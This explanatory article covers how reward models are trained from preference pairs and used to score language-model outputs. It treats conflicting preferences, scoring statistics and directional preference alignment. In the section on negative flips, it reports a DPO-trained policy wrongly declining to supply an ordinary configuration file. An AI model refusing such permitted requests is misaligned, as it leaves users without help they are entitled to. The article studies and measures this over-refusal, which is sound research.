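# Scoring Generated Responses with Reward Models When Preferences Conflict

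## Reward models, preference pairs and conflicting preferences

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that should be higher for responses people would like more. Developers first built reward models to help train language models, because it is impractical to have people read every answer a model produces during training. Reward models are attractive for evaluation for the same reason. An evaluator gives a finished language model a few thousand prompts, collects the answers and uses the reward model to grade them. The grades are easy to interpret when everyone wants the same thing from an answer, but people often want conflicting things, and a single number then has to represent all of their preferences.

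Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A short answer, S, is one sentence: "Blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water with a little dish soap, and wash as usual." A long answer, L, takes 250 words to distinguish fresh stains from dried ones, compare salt, vinegar and peroxide, and warn against the tumble dryer. Two users can reasonably prefer different answers. One is in the middle of a dinner party and prefers S because it is brief, while the other has found a week-old stain and prefers L for its detail.

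### Policies and preference pairs

Researchers call the language model a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, define it as a map from a prompt $x$ to a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. The policy builds a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Sampling means drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating until the response ends. Because each draw is random, asking about the wine stain twice will probably produce two different answers.

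Since a response is a chain of draws, its probability is a product, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum over the tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every term is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have much lower log-probabilities. Suppose response S has 25 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and response L has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. Their log-probabilities are about −17 and −107, respectively. Although each token of L is more probable than any token of S, L as a whole is less probable by a factor of roughly $10^{39}$.

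A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred ($y_w$, for "win") and the other as dispreferred ($y_l$, for "lose"). The mark usually comes from a paid rater who saw both. When several raters judge the same pair, the dataset's makers tend to keep only the majority's choice, so a five-to-four vote leaves the same record as a nine-to-nothing vote. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets at the time either used a single rater or published only the aggregated label.

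### From pairs to scores

To get from pairs to scores, nearly everyone uses a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both answers doesn't change these probabilities. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Under this theory, the gap between S and L is therefore meaningful, but the gap between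 S's score of 4.2 and the 1.7 given to a sonnet written for another prompt is not.

Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, started from a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every two responses in a ranking made one comparison. For each comparison the training loss is

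$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

which is close to zero when the preferred response is already far ahead and grows as it falls behind. Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, most strongly where the current order is wrong.

If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers L and the rest prefer S, the average loss is lowest when the gap $r(L) - r(S)$ equals $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The ideal gap is about 0.4 when 60% prefer L, and zero when raters split evenly. Zero is also the ideal gap for two answers that nobody can tell apart, so even a perfectly trained reward model can't distinguish raters who don't care from raters divided into two equal camps that care a lot.

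### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the policy first learns from answers that people wrote. A frozen copy from this stage becomes the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing unusual texts on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

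Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which the policy's probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss that needs nothing but the preference pairs and two language models:

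$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is called the *implicit reward*. Because it is measured relative to the reference model, the loss depends on how far training has moved the policy in favour of $y_w$, not on whether $y_w$ is now the more probable response. If the reference model gives L odds of one in $10^{39}$ against S, DPO can improve those odds enormously and reach a low loss while S remains far more probable. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move to produce a given implicit-reward gap. A gap of 1 requires the difference between the two log-probabilities to shift by 10 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 2 at $\beta = 0.5$.

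Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods have the same optimum when data is unlimited and the networks can represent both the true reward and the best policy. If either condition fails, their performance can differ, and which does better depends on which network is weaker.

### Three ways for preferences to be mixed

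All of this machinery assumes one hidden score per response. That assumption can fail in several ways, which papers often run together.

Two objectives can conflict on a single prompt, even for a single annotator. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The response that follows the request more completely is more helpful but also more harmful, so annotators ranked the two criteria separately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper, also used a separate dataset for each quality. Reward models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, but models trained on both could learn to help where that was appropriate and decline where it wasn't. Ouyang and colleagues handled the conflict by telling labelers to put helpfulness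 first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

The most recent results are less favorable to mixing. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on the helpful part of Anthropic's data, the harmless part, or both. On an easy set of chat comparisons, the harmless-only models chose the better answer 18% of the time (chance is 50%), the helpful-only models 87%, and the mixed models 88%. On one adversarial set, built to catch answers that only look helpful, the harmless-only models scored 74%, the helpful-only models 23%, and the mixed models 21%. On these two sets, at least, the mixed models had both the strength and the weakness of the helpful-only models. However, all 54 came from small model families (GPT-2 and SmolLM2), and Bai and colleagues had found that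 larger reward models do better on both qualities at once, so the models' small size may explain some of this result.

People can also disagree about the same pair while applying the same criterion. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which they considered high. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two public datasets. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators chose different responses and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They hand-coded a sample of these pairs and found that verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, respectively, while outright errors in the responses did so in 14% and 24%. In one case, similar to the wine stain example,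 the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. A vote for either is hard to dismiss as noise. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, pointed out that if two users prefer the longer answer and a third prefers the shorter, a reward model with a single score learns the taste of an "average user" and neglects the third user's preference.

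Finally, the training data itself can contain conflicting labels, which can come from either of the conflicts above or from carelessness. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the pairs on which different objectives favour different responses. In BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, 54% of pairs conflict. In HelpSteer, 12% conflict with three objectives and 18% with five. They also trained policies on subsets of equal size with 0, 30, 60 and 90% conflicting pairs, and results on both objectives fell as the share rose. With one of the two training methods, the policy trained on 90% conflicting pairs was hardly better than before preference training.

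Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the two DPO losses on a conflicting pair being exact opposites, $\mathcal{L}_1 = -\mathcal{L}_2$, which slightly overstates the conflict. The gradients do pull in opposite directions, but the losses are $-\log\sigma(d)$ and $-\log\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the implicit-reward gap, and their sum, weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$, has a minimum at $d = \log(w_1/w_2)$. At equal weights the minimum is at $d = 0$, so a policy trained equally on S-over-L and L-over-S learns to keep the relative probability of the two answers the same as in the reference model.

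Developers shouldn't necessarily discard conflicting pairs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, fewer conflicts also meant a narrower range of trade-offs to choose from afterwards. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) compared a method that keeps conflicting pairs with a variant that uses the same labelling budget only on non-conflicting ones, and concluded that informative conflicts can be useful supervision. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, studied pairs whose preferred response does worse on a measured criterion such as length, as when raters choose L but the product is supposed to be terse. Small updates on those pairs tend to push the policy further from the criterion, while updates on the remaining pairs tend to pull it back, so the direction of drift depends on the balance between them.

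Researchers have no standard term for conflicting preferences. Li and colleagues write of "preference conflicts", Tanwar and Atanasova of "alignment tension", and Zhang and colleagues of "diverging preferences". *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses "conflicting objectives", while *MixDPO* (2026) uses "preference heterogeneity" and separates the direction of a preference from its strength. "Pluralistic alignment" is broader. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the question of how a model should represent many people's preferences, as opposed to personalisation, which concerns whether a response suits one particular user. *Mixed preference directions* can serve as an umbrella term for any setting in which objectives, people or training labels favour opposite changes to a response. A preference direction specifies which way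 someone wants each attribute of the response to change, and how much weight they give it.

The wine stain can be an example of all three. Thoroughness and brevity are two objectives, the dinner host and the owner of the week-old stain are two people, and a dataset that recorded both their votes would contain the same pair with opposite labels. A developer who has trained a policy on data like that can evaluate it in two ways. One is to generate a new answer to the question with the policy and score that answer with a reward model. The other is to check whether the policy's probabilities rank the existing responses, S and L, in the same order as the label.

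## How a reward model scores free generations

To grade new answers with a reward model, an evaluator chooses prompts, generates responses, and formats each prompt and response for the reward model. The evaluator then records the scores, aggregates them, and compares the result with a baseline on the same prompts. Each step is simple but involves choices that can change the result.

### From prompts to scores

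The choice of prompts determines which abilities an evaluation measures. Evaluations tend to use between a few hundred and a few thousand prompts. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 from one dataset and about 500 from each of two others. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used 4,000, split equally among chat, instruction following, maths and coding. They compared five policies and found that none was best in every category, so a different mix of prompts could have produced a different overall winner.

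Decoding settings control how the policy's probabilities become text. The most important is the temperature, a number that divides the log-probabilities of possible next tokens before sampling. At a temperature of 1, which Hasanaliyev and colleagues used, sampling follows the policy's own distribution. Pace and colleagues used 0.7, which changes the probabilities in a choice between two tokens from 70% and 30% to 77% and 23%. Lower temperatures make rare answers rarer, including bad ones, so a policy that is usually excellent and occasionally awful will probably look better at 0.7 than at 1. The evaluator should use the settings that real users will get.

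A policy's average reward also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. *p1* (2026), a paper on optimising system prompts, splits the variance in that average into random differences between sampled responses and differences between system prompts. The system prompt mattered much more than the random differences on IFBench, a test of instruction following, but it mattered less on AIME, a maths competition. Sampling more responses reduces the random variation in the average, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative system prompt.

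Next, the evaluator inserts the prompt and response into the reward model's template, the fixed format in which it expects a conversation. Some templates only mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins. The one Mao and colleagues used also contains an instruction to rate the answer from 0 to 100 on six qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity. A poor template can make the scores unreliable. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 on one test when the template was unlike the chats that reward models learn from. They scored between 0.693 and 0.787 when the template included an instruction that matched the task.

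The reward model then processes the text and returns a score, though some models return several, one for each attribute. The score often comes from the network's internal state at the end-of-sequence token, which closes the response (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook). Truncation is therefore a particular risk for long answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) truncated inputs from the right at 4,096 tokens, so any answer that ran past the limit would be scored without its ending. Hardware matters far less. When they rescored responses on a different type of GPU at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or above.

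### Scores are only comparable within a prompt

Preference pairs determine the gaps between the scores for one prompt but not their overall level, which is why comparing a stain-removal answer with a sonnet by score is meaningless. To prove this, take any reward model $r$, add an amount $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and call the result $r'$. For any preference pair,

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = \big[r(x,y_w) + b(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + b(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

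The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so it is the same for $r$ and $r'$ on every pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the same proof. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that the shift also doesn't change pairwise accuracy or which response is chosen as best for each prompt.

A score of 4.2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, and a score of zero doesn't mean that it is mediocre. Percentage differences between scores are meaningless too. If one policy averages 1.6 and another 0.96, the first looks 67% better, but adding 10 to every score shrinks its advantage to 6% without changing any preferences.

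Comparing two policies by their mean scores is still valid if both answered the same prompts. The difference between the means is the average of the within-prompt differences, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[r(x_i, y_i^A) - r(x_i, y_i^B)\big]$, and the offset $b(x_i)$ cancels in each of them. If the policies answered different prompts, the offsets don't cancel, and the policy that happened to get prompts with higher offsets looks better.

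Scores from two different reward models aren't comparable even on the same prompts, because the size of a gap depends on the raters behind the training data. The ideal gap between L and S is 0.4 if 60% of raters prefer L, but 2.2 if 90% do, as might happen among raters with a stronger shared taste for detail. A half-point improvement under one reward model can therefore be a bigger achievement than a one-point improvement under another.

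The prompt accounts for more of the variation in reward models' scores than in human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, this share was 34–64% for six reward models but about zero for the human ratings of the same answers. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45–65% for eighteen scorers (reward models and language models acting as judges) and 26% for the human ratings. They also set a cut-off score that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. For five of the six reward models, the same cut-off kept 26–35% of the other half, but 46–60% of HelpSteer2. Better answers in HelpSteer2 could explain some of that increase, but a developer using the cut-off as a quality standard couldn't tell how much.

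The prompt-level part of the score carries some information about response quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference answers before selecting the top 30% of HelpSteer responses. This lowered human raters' helpfulness scores for the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reward models had evidently learned something about which prompts had good answers, even though the loss doesn't require it. Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which they call speculation. Training data usually contains many prompts with only a few answers each, which may push the network towards a single scale. Some kinds of answer, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

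Developers who need comparable scores across prompts can train for them. They can use numerical ratings instead of pairs, because a loss that penalises the distance between score and rating changes when $b(x)$ changes. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, a reward model that learned each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by an otherwise identical model that learned only the differences within prompts, even though it was slightly less accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). Developers can also have raters compare answers to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues the Bradley-Terry model permits. The offsets no longer cancel in such a comparison, so the loss constrains them.

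### Mean score and win rate

Once every response has a score, the evaluator has to summarise a few thousand numbers. The mean score difference and the paired win rate are the usual choices. For the win rate, the evaluator counts the share of prompts on which one policy's response scores higher than the other's, with ties typically counting as half. The two can disagree even with the same responses and the same reward model. Suppose policies A and B each answer five prompts once:

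| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.60 |
| Policy B | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.7 | −3.0 | 0.96 |
| B minus A | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −4.0 | −0.64 |

B wins four of five prompts, or 80%, but A has the higher mean score. Perhaps the fifth prompt is about removing a wine stain, and B recommends tumble drying, which can set the stain. That mistake counts no more toward the win rate than a slightly clumsy sentence would, but it lowers B's mean by more than the four small improvements raise it.

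The Bradley-Terry model converts each gap into the probability that a rater prefers B's answer. A gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of −4.0 gives 2%. The average over the five prompts is 44%, so A is slightly ahead by this measure. The 80% win rate overstates how often people would choose B because it counts four nearly even comparisons as full wins.

The mean also has a weakness, because it depends most on the largest score gaps, which preference data determines least precisely. A gap of 4 implies that 98.2% of raters agree and a gap of 7 implies 99.9%, but no ordinary dataset has enough votes on one pair to distinguish the two. Another reward model could rank every pair the same way but give B's bad answer 0.5 instead of −3.0. B's mean would then be 1.66, and B would win on both measures. When the mean and the win rate disagree, an evaluator should probably look at the answers with the largest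 gaps before trusting either measure.

### Intervals

Five prompts are far too few to settle anything, and an interval makes this visible. For the mean, the evaluator takes the within-prompt differences $d_i$, computes their average $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, and reports

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $t$ is about 2 for large samples (2.78 for five prompts). In the example, $\bar d = -0.64$ and $s_d = 1.88$, so the 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to +1.7. Pairing is important here. An interval built from the separate spreads of A's and B's scores would include the variation in $b(x)$, which has nothing to do with either policy.

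A win rate is a proportion, so the evaluator can use a standard interval for proportions. Wilson's method, which works well in small samples, gives 38% to 96% for four wins out of five. Both intervals in the example are compatible with no difference between the policies. But more data wouldn't reconcile the two measures. If the same pattern held over 1,000 prompts, the win rate would be 80% give or take 2.5 points and the mean difference would be −0.64 give or take 0.1, so the win rate would be clear evidence for one policy and the mean difference for the other.

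The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for both measures, and for more complicated ones. The evaluator draws $n$ prompts at random with replacement, keeps both policies' scores for each drawn prompt together, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this method and reselected the top-scoring responses within every resample, so that the interval also included the uncertainty in the selection. When they compared training methods, they resampled the training runs too, because two runs of the same method can produce different models.

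If a policy answers each prompt several times, the evaluator should still resample prompts, not individual responses. Ten answers to one prompt are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how the policy handles prompts in general. With $K$ answers from each policy to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the estimated mean difference is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}\right)$$

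where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true difference from prompt to prompt and $s^2$ is the combined sampling variance of the two policies' answers. Extra answers shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both.

None of these intervals accounts for errors in the reward model. If the model systematically scores long answers too highly, a large sample gives a narrow interval around a biased figure.

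### Prompts on which training lowered the score

A policy's mean reward score can rise after preference training even when many individual answers get worse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted these declines in *FlipGuard*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on preferred responses from several datasets, then trained it further with DPO or with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that many RLHF systems used at the time. For about 1,000 test prompts per dataset, a reward model scored the answers from before and after this second stage. Zhu and colleagues ignored score changes of less than 0.1 and called every larger drop a "negative flip".

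| Dataset | Method | Score fell | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | PPO | 37.7% | 50.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | DPO | 55.9% | 39.9% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | PPO | 20.5% | 61.6% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | DPO | 43.4% | 48.3% |
| Summarization | PPO | 43.2% | 30.3% |
| Summarization | DPO | 39.8% | 57.4% |

Even in the best case, the score fell on a fifth of the prompts. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with three other starting models, the score rose on more prompts than it fell on with each model, but it still fell on 31–39% of them. In one example, a user asked for a configuration file for a piece of messaging software. The original policy supplied one, while the DPO-trained policy apologised that it couldn't provide such files directly and offered to help with the setup. Their remedy,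 FlipGuard, detects prompts where the policy has declined and adds a penalty that pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour on them. On UltraFeedback, FlipGuard reduced the share of prompts with a lower score from 37.7% to 33.6% with PPO and from 55.9% to 46.7% with DPO.

If responses are random samples, an unchanged policy that answers the same prompts twice will also score lower the second time on nearly half of them. A lower score on 38% of prompts therefore doesn't prove that training made 38% of the policy's answers worse. Averaging scores over several responses per prompt before and after training would help distinguish real declines from chance. The percentages also depend on the judge. For the DPO-trained policy on UltraFeedback, Llama 3 70B, a language model acting as a judge, rated the new answer worse on only 24.1% of prompts, less than half the reward model's figure. We can't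 conclude from these percentages that PPO is better than DPO, because Zhu and colleagues didn't search for the best settings for either and warn against comparing them directly.

When preferences conflict, the mean score can hide opposite changes in different groups of prompts. Training that makes every answer longer might raise scores on questions that call for detail and lower them on questions that call for a single sentence. The mean would then rise or fall depending on which group was larger or had bigger changes, and an evaluator who saw only the mean would not know that scores had moved in both directions.

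### Repeated samples

A single answer reveals only part of what a policy would do with a prompt. Its *expected reward* on a prompt is the average score it would get over endless repeated samples:

$$\mathrm{ER}_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

Hasanaliyev and colleagues estimated expected reward by averaging the scores of 32 responses per prompt, which reduces the sampling error to about 18% of the spread of individual scores. They also proved that if policy 1's expected reward on a prompt exceeds policy 0's by $\Delta$, and the scores of both policies have thin tails with a spread of at most $\sigma$, a random response from policy 1 beats one from policy 0 with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}$. This bound is weak for small advantages. It rises above 50% only when $\Delta$ exceeds about $1.7\sigma$, although with normally distributed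 scores an advantage of one $\sigma$ already gives a 76% chance of winning. Without thin tails, a policy can have the higher expected reward and still lose most comparisons, for example if it usually answers badly but occasionally brilliantly, the reverse of policy B's situation.

In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This measures the quality of the policy's best answers more than its typical ones. It also exaggerates progress if the same reward model selects and grades the responses. The best of $N$ responses beats one fresh response from the same policy with probability $N/(N+1)$, because each of the $N+1$ responses is equally likely to score highest. With 64 responses, an unchanged policy would win 98% of comparisons. Pace and colleagues selected the best of 64, so they had a separately trained model and GPT-4 judge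 the winners. Mao and colleagues gave their method and the baseline five candidates each, because five candidates against one would have won 83% of comparisons under the selecting reward model by chance alone.

Expected rewards also vary a great deal from prompt to prompt, and Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that much of this variation can be predicted from the prompt alone. They trained a linear model to predict a policy's expected reward from an embedding of the prompt (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). With one of their three reward models, its predictions explained 46–59% of the variance between prompts, depending on the policy, and 19–50% within a single category, such as coding or maths. With the other two reward models, the predictions explained 22–45% overall and were no better than guessing the average in a few categories. The study averaged the 32 scores for each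 prompt, so these figures don't measure how much a policy's answers to the same prompt vary in score.

Some of the predictable variation may come from the reward model's arbitrary offsets, which would be the same for every policy and so cancel when policies are compared. To test whether the policies themselves differed, Hasanaliyev and colleagues sent each prompt to the policy with the highest predicted expected reward, after adjusting for cost. With two of the three reward models, this did better than sending every prompt in a category to the policy with the best average there. So even among coding questions, the better policy varied from question to question, and the predictions could partly be used to identify it.

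## Scoring one response against several preferences

An evaluator who knows what each user wants can score several attributes of a response separately and weight the scores differently for each user. The scores form a *reward vector*, and each user's weights form that user's *direction*.

### From a reward vector to a score

Suppose a reward model rates answers to the wine-stain question from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and verbosity. The short answer, S, gets (60, 20), and the long answer, L, gets (70, 80). The verbosity score only measures how much an answer elaborates, and users can differ over whether that is good. The user with the week-old stain wants detail, so their preference direction is (0.8, 0.6). The dinner host wants brevity, so theirs is (0.8, −0.6). Both users give helpfulness the same weight.

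To turn the vector into a number, the evaluator multiplies each score by the user's weight for that attribute and adds the results. This is the inner product:

$$R(x, v, y) = v \cdot r(x,y) = \sum_{i} v_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

For the user who wants detail, S scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 60, and L scores 104. For the host, S scores 36 and L only 8. The evaluator can now compare policies that treat the two users in different ways:

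| Policy | User who wants detail | User who wants brevity | Mean over users | Score in the average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes L | 104 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Always writes S | 60 | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| Gives each user their own answer | 104 | 36 | 70 | 52 |
| Gives each user the other's answer | 60 | 8 | 34 | 52 |

The last column shows the scores when the evaluator averages the two directions first. The verbosity weights cancel, leaving (0.8, 0), and the policy that gives each user their own answer scores 52. Although this policy is the best one for both users, it scores below always writing L and ties with the policy that gets both users exactly wrong.

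This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If every user asks the same question, the mean over users splits into two parts:

$$\overline{v \cdot r} = \bar v \cdot \bar r + \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(v_i, r_i)$$

The covariance is positive when users who put more weight on an attribute get responses that score higher on it. A policy whose responses don't depend on the user has zero covariance, so the average direction ranks such policies correctly. In the example, giving each user their own answer adds 18 points and swapping the answers subtracts 18. The average direction leaves out the covariance term, which contains the whole benefit of personalisation.

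The mean over users also has a problem, because it treats a point as equally valuable to everyone. Always writing L has a higher mean than always writing S because L scores 44 points higher for one user and only 28 lower for the other. But the best possible answer scores 140 in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and only 80 in the direction (0.8, −0.6), so the two users' points may not be comparable. If the evaluator counted satisfied users instead, the two fixed policies would tie.

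### Where reward vectors come from

An evaluator can get a reward vector from one model with several outputs or from several reward models. Wang and colleagues used one model, adding a layer to Mistral 7B that returns ten numbers, five for attributes that human raters scored in HelpSteer and five for attributes that GPT-4 scored in UltraFeedback. They rescaled all the ratings to 0–100 and trained the model to minimise the squared distance between its outputs and the ratings. Their helpfulness score averages the outputs for four UltraFeedback attributes, and their verbosity score is the output for HelpSteer's verbosity attribute.

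Developers can instead train one reward model per objective and list the scores. They can then add an objective without retraining anything, or combine models that other people have published. But separately trained reward models spread their scores over different ranges. Unlike the arbitrary offsets, these differences in spread don't cancel when comparing responses to the same prompt, and they change what the weights mean. If verbosity ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, S would get 2 and L would get 8. The host's direction would then give S 46.8 and L 51.2, and the host would appear to prefer the long answer. The evaluator must therefore put the scores on comparable scales before applying a direction.

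Attributes can also overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together. A policy that maximises helpfulness alone will therefore probably write longer answers, and length can still affect the score when verbosity has a weight of zero.

### Directional Preference Alignment

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the policy a direction by putting its weights in the system prompt, and trains the policy to follow them. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds of training. In each round after the first, they drew five directions for every training prompt, had the policy write 16 responses for each direction, and kept the one with the highest inner product. They then fine-tuned the policy on the responses they had kept.

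With two attributes, a single angle describes a direction. At 0° only helpfulness counts, positive angles reward verbosity, and negative angles penalise it. The user who wants detail is at about 37° and the host at about −37°. S and L tie at about −9.5°, so anyone between there and −90° should get S. Wang and colleagues drew their training directions uniformly between −45° and 0°. They saw no need to reward verbosity explicitly, since training for helpfulness already tends to increase it. They therefore trained their policy on preferences like the host's, but not on preferences for detail for its own sake.

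An earlier method, SteerLM, has the user specify target scores instead of weights, such as a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A response with those scores may not exist. A helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* can't be a few words long, and a policy that receives an impossible target may produce almost anything. Directions avoid this problem because one of the responses a policy can write will always have the highest inner product with the chosen direction, even if it isn't very good.

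Wang and colleagues evaluated DPA on 2,000 prompts with ten directions, using their own reward model as the scorer. DPA achieved better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than SteerLM, DPO and the model it started from after the first round, and each later round improved on the one before. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the two scorers' different preferences, since a policy can fit one closely without doing well under the other. DPA probably benefited in the first comparison because the reward model that graded the responses had also selected the training examples.

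### Directional neighbourhood consensus

Mao and colleagues tested directions that DPA's training didn't cover. Their method, directional neighbourhood consensus, leaves the policy unchanged. It picks five directions within 30° of the target direction, generates one response for each, and keeps the response with the highest inner product with the target direction. The baseline generates five responses for the target direction itself and picks the best in the same way.

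The eight targets ran from 10° to 45° in steps of 5°, so all of them reward verbosity and lie outside DPA's training range. Mao and colleagues tried the method on DPA's policy, a DPO-trained policy and an ordinary instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, and gave all three the weights in the same system prompt. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which saw the weights and both responses. They also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, on two of the targets, crowdworkers, with three people judging each pair. The table gives the win rate of the neighbourhood method over the baseline on HelpSteer2 prompts:

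| Policy | GPT-4o-mini, 20° | GPT-4o-mini, 45° | Claude, 20° | Claude, 45° | People, 20° | People, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 57.8% | 68.8% | 53.0% | 60.9% | 50.6% | 72.1% |
| DPO | 53.6% | 54.5% | 51.6% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 50.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 94.3% | 53.4% | 83.5% | 55.6% | 85.5% |

All three kinds of judge found a large benefit at 45° for DPA's policy and the instruction-tuned one, and little or none for the DPO-trained one. The result is weaker on other prompts. The instruction-tuned policy's 94.3% falls to 59.8% on HelpSteer and 52.4% on UltraFeedback. DPA's policy at 45° scores 64.3% on HelpSteer with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but 52.2% with Claude.

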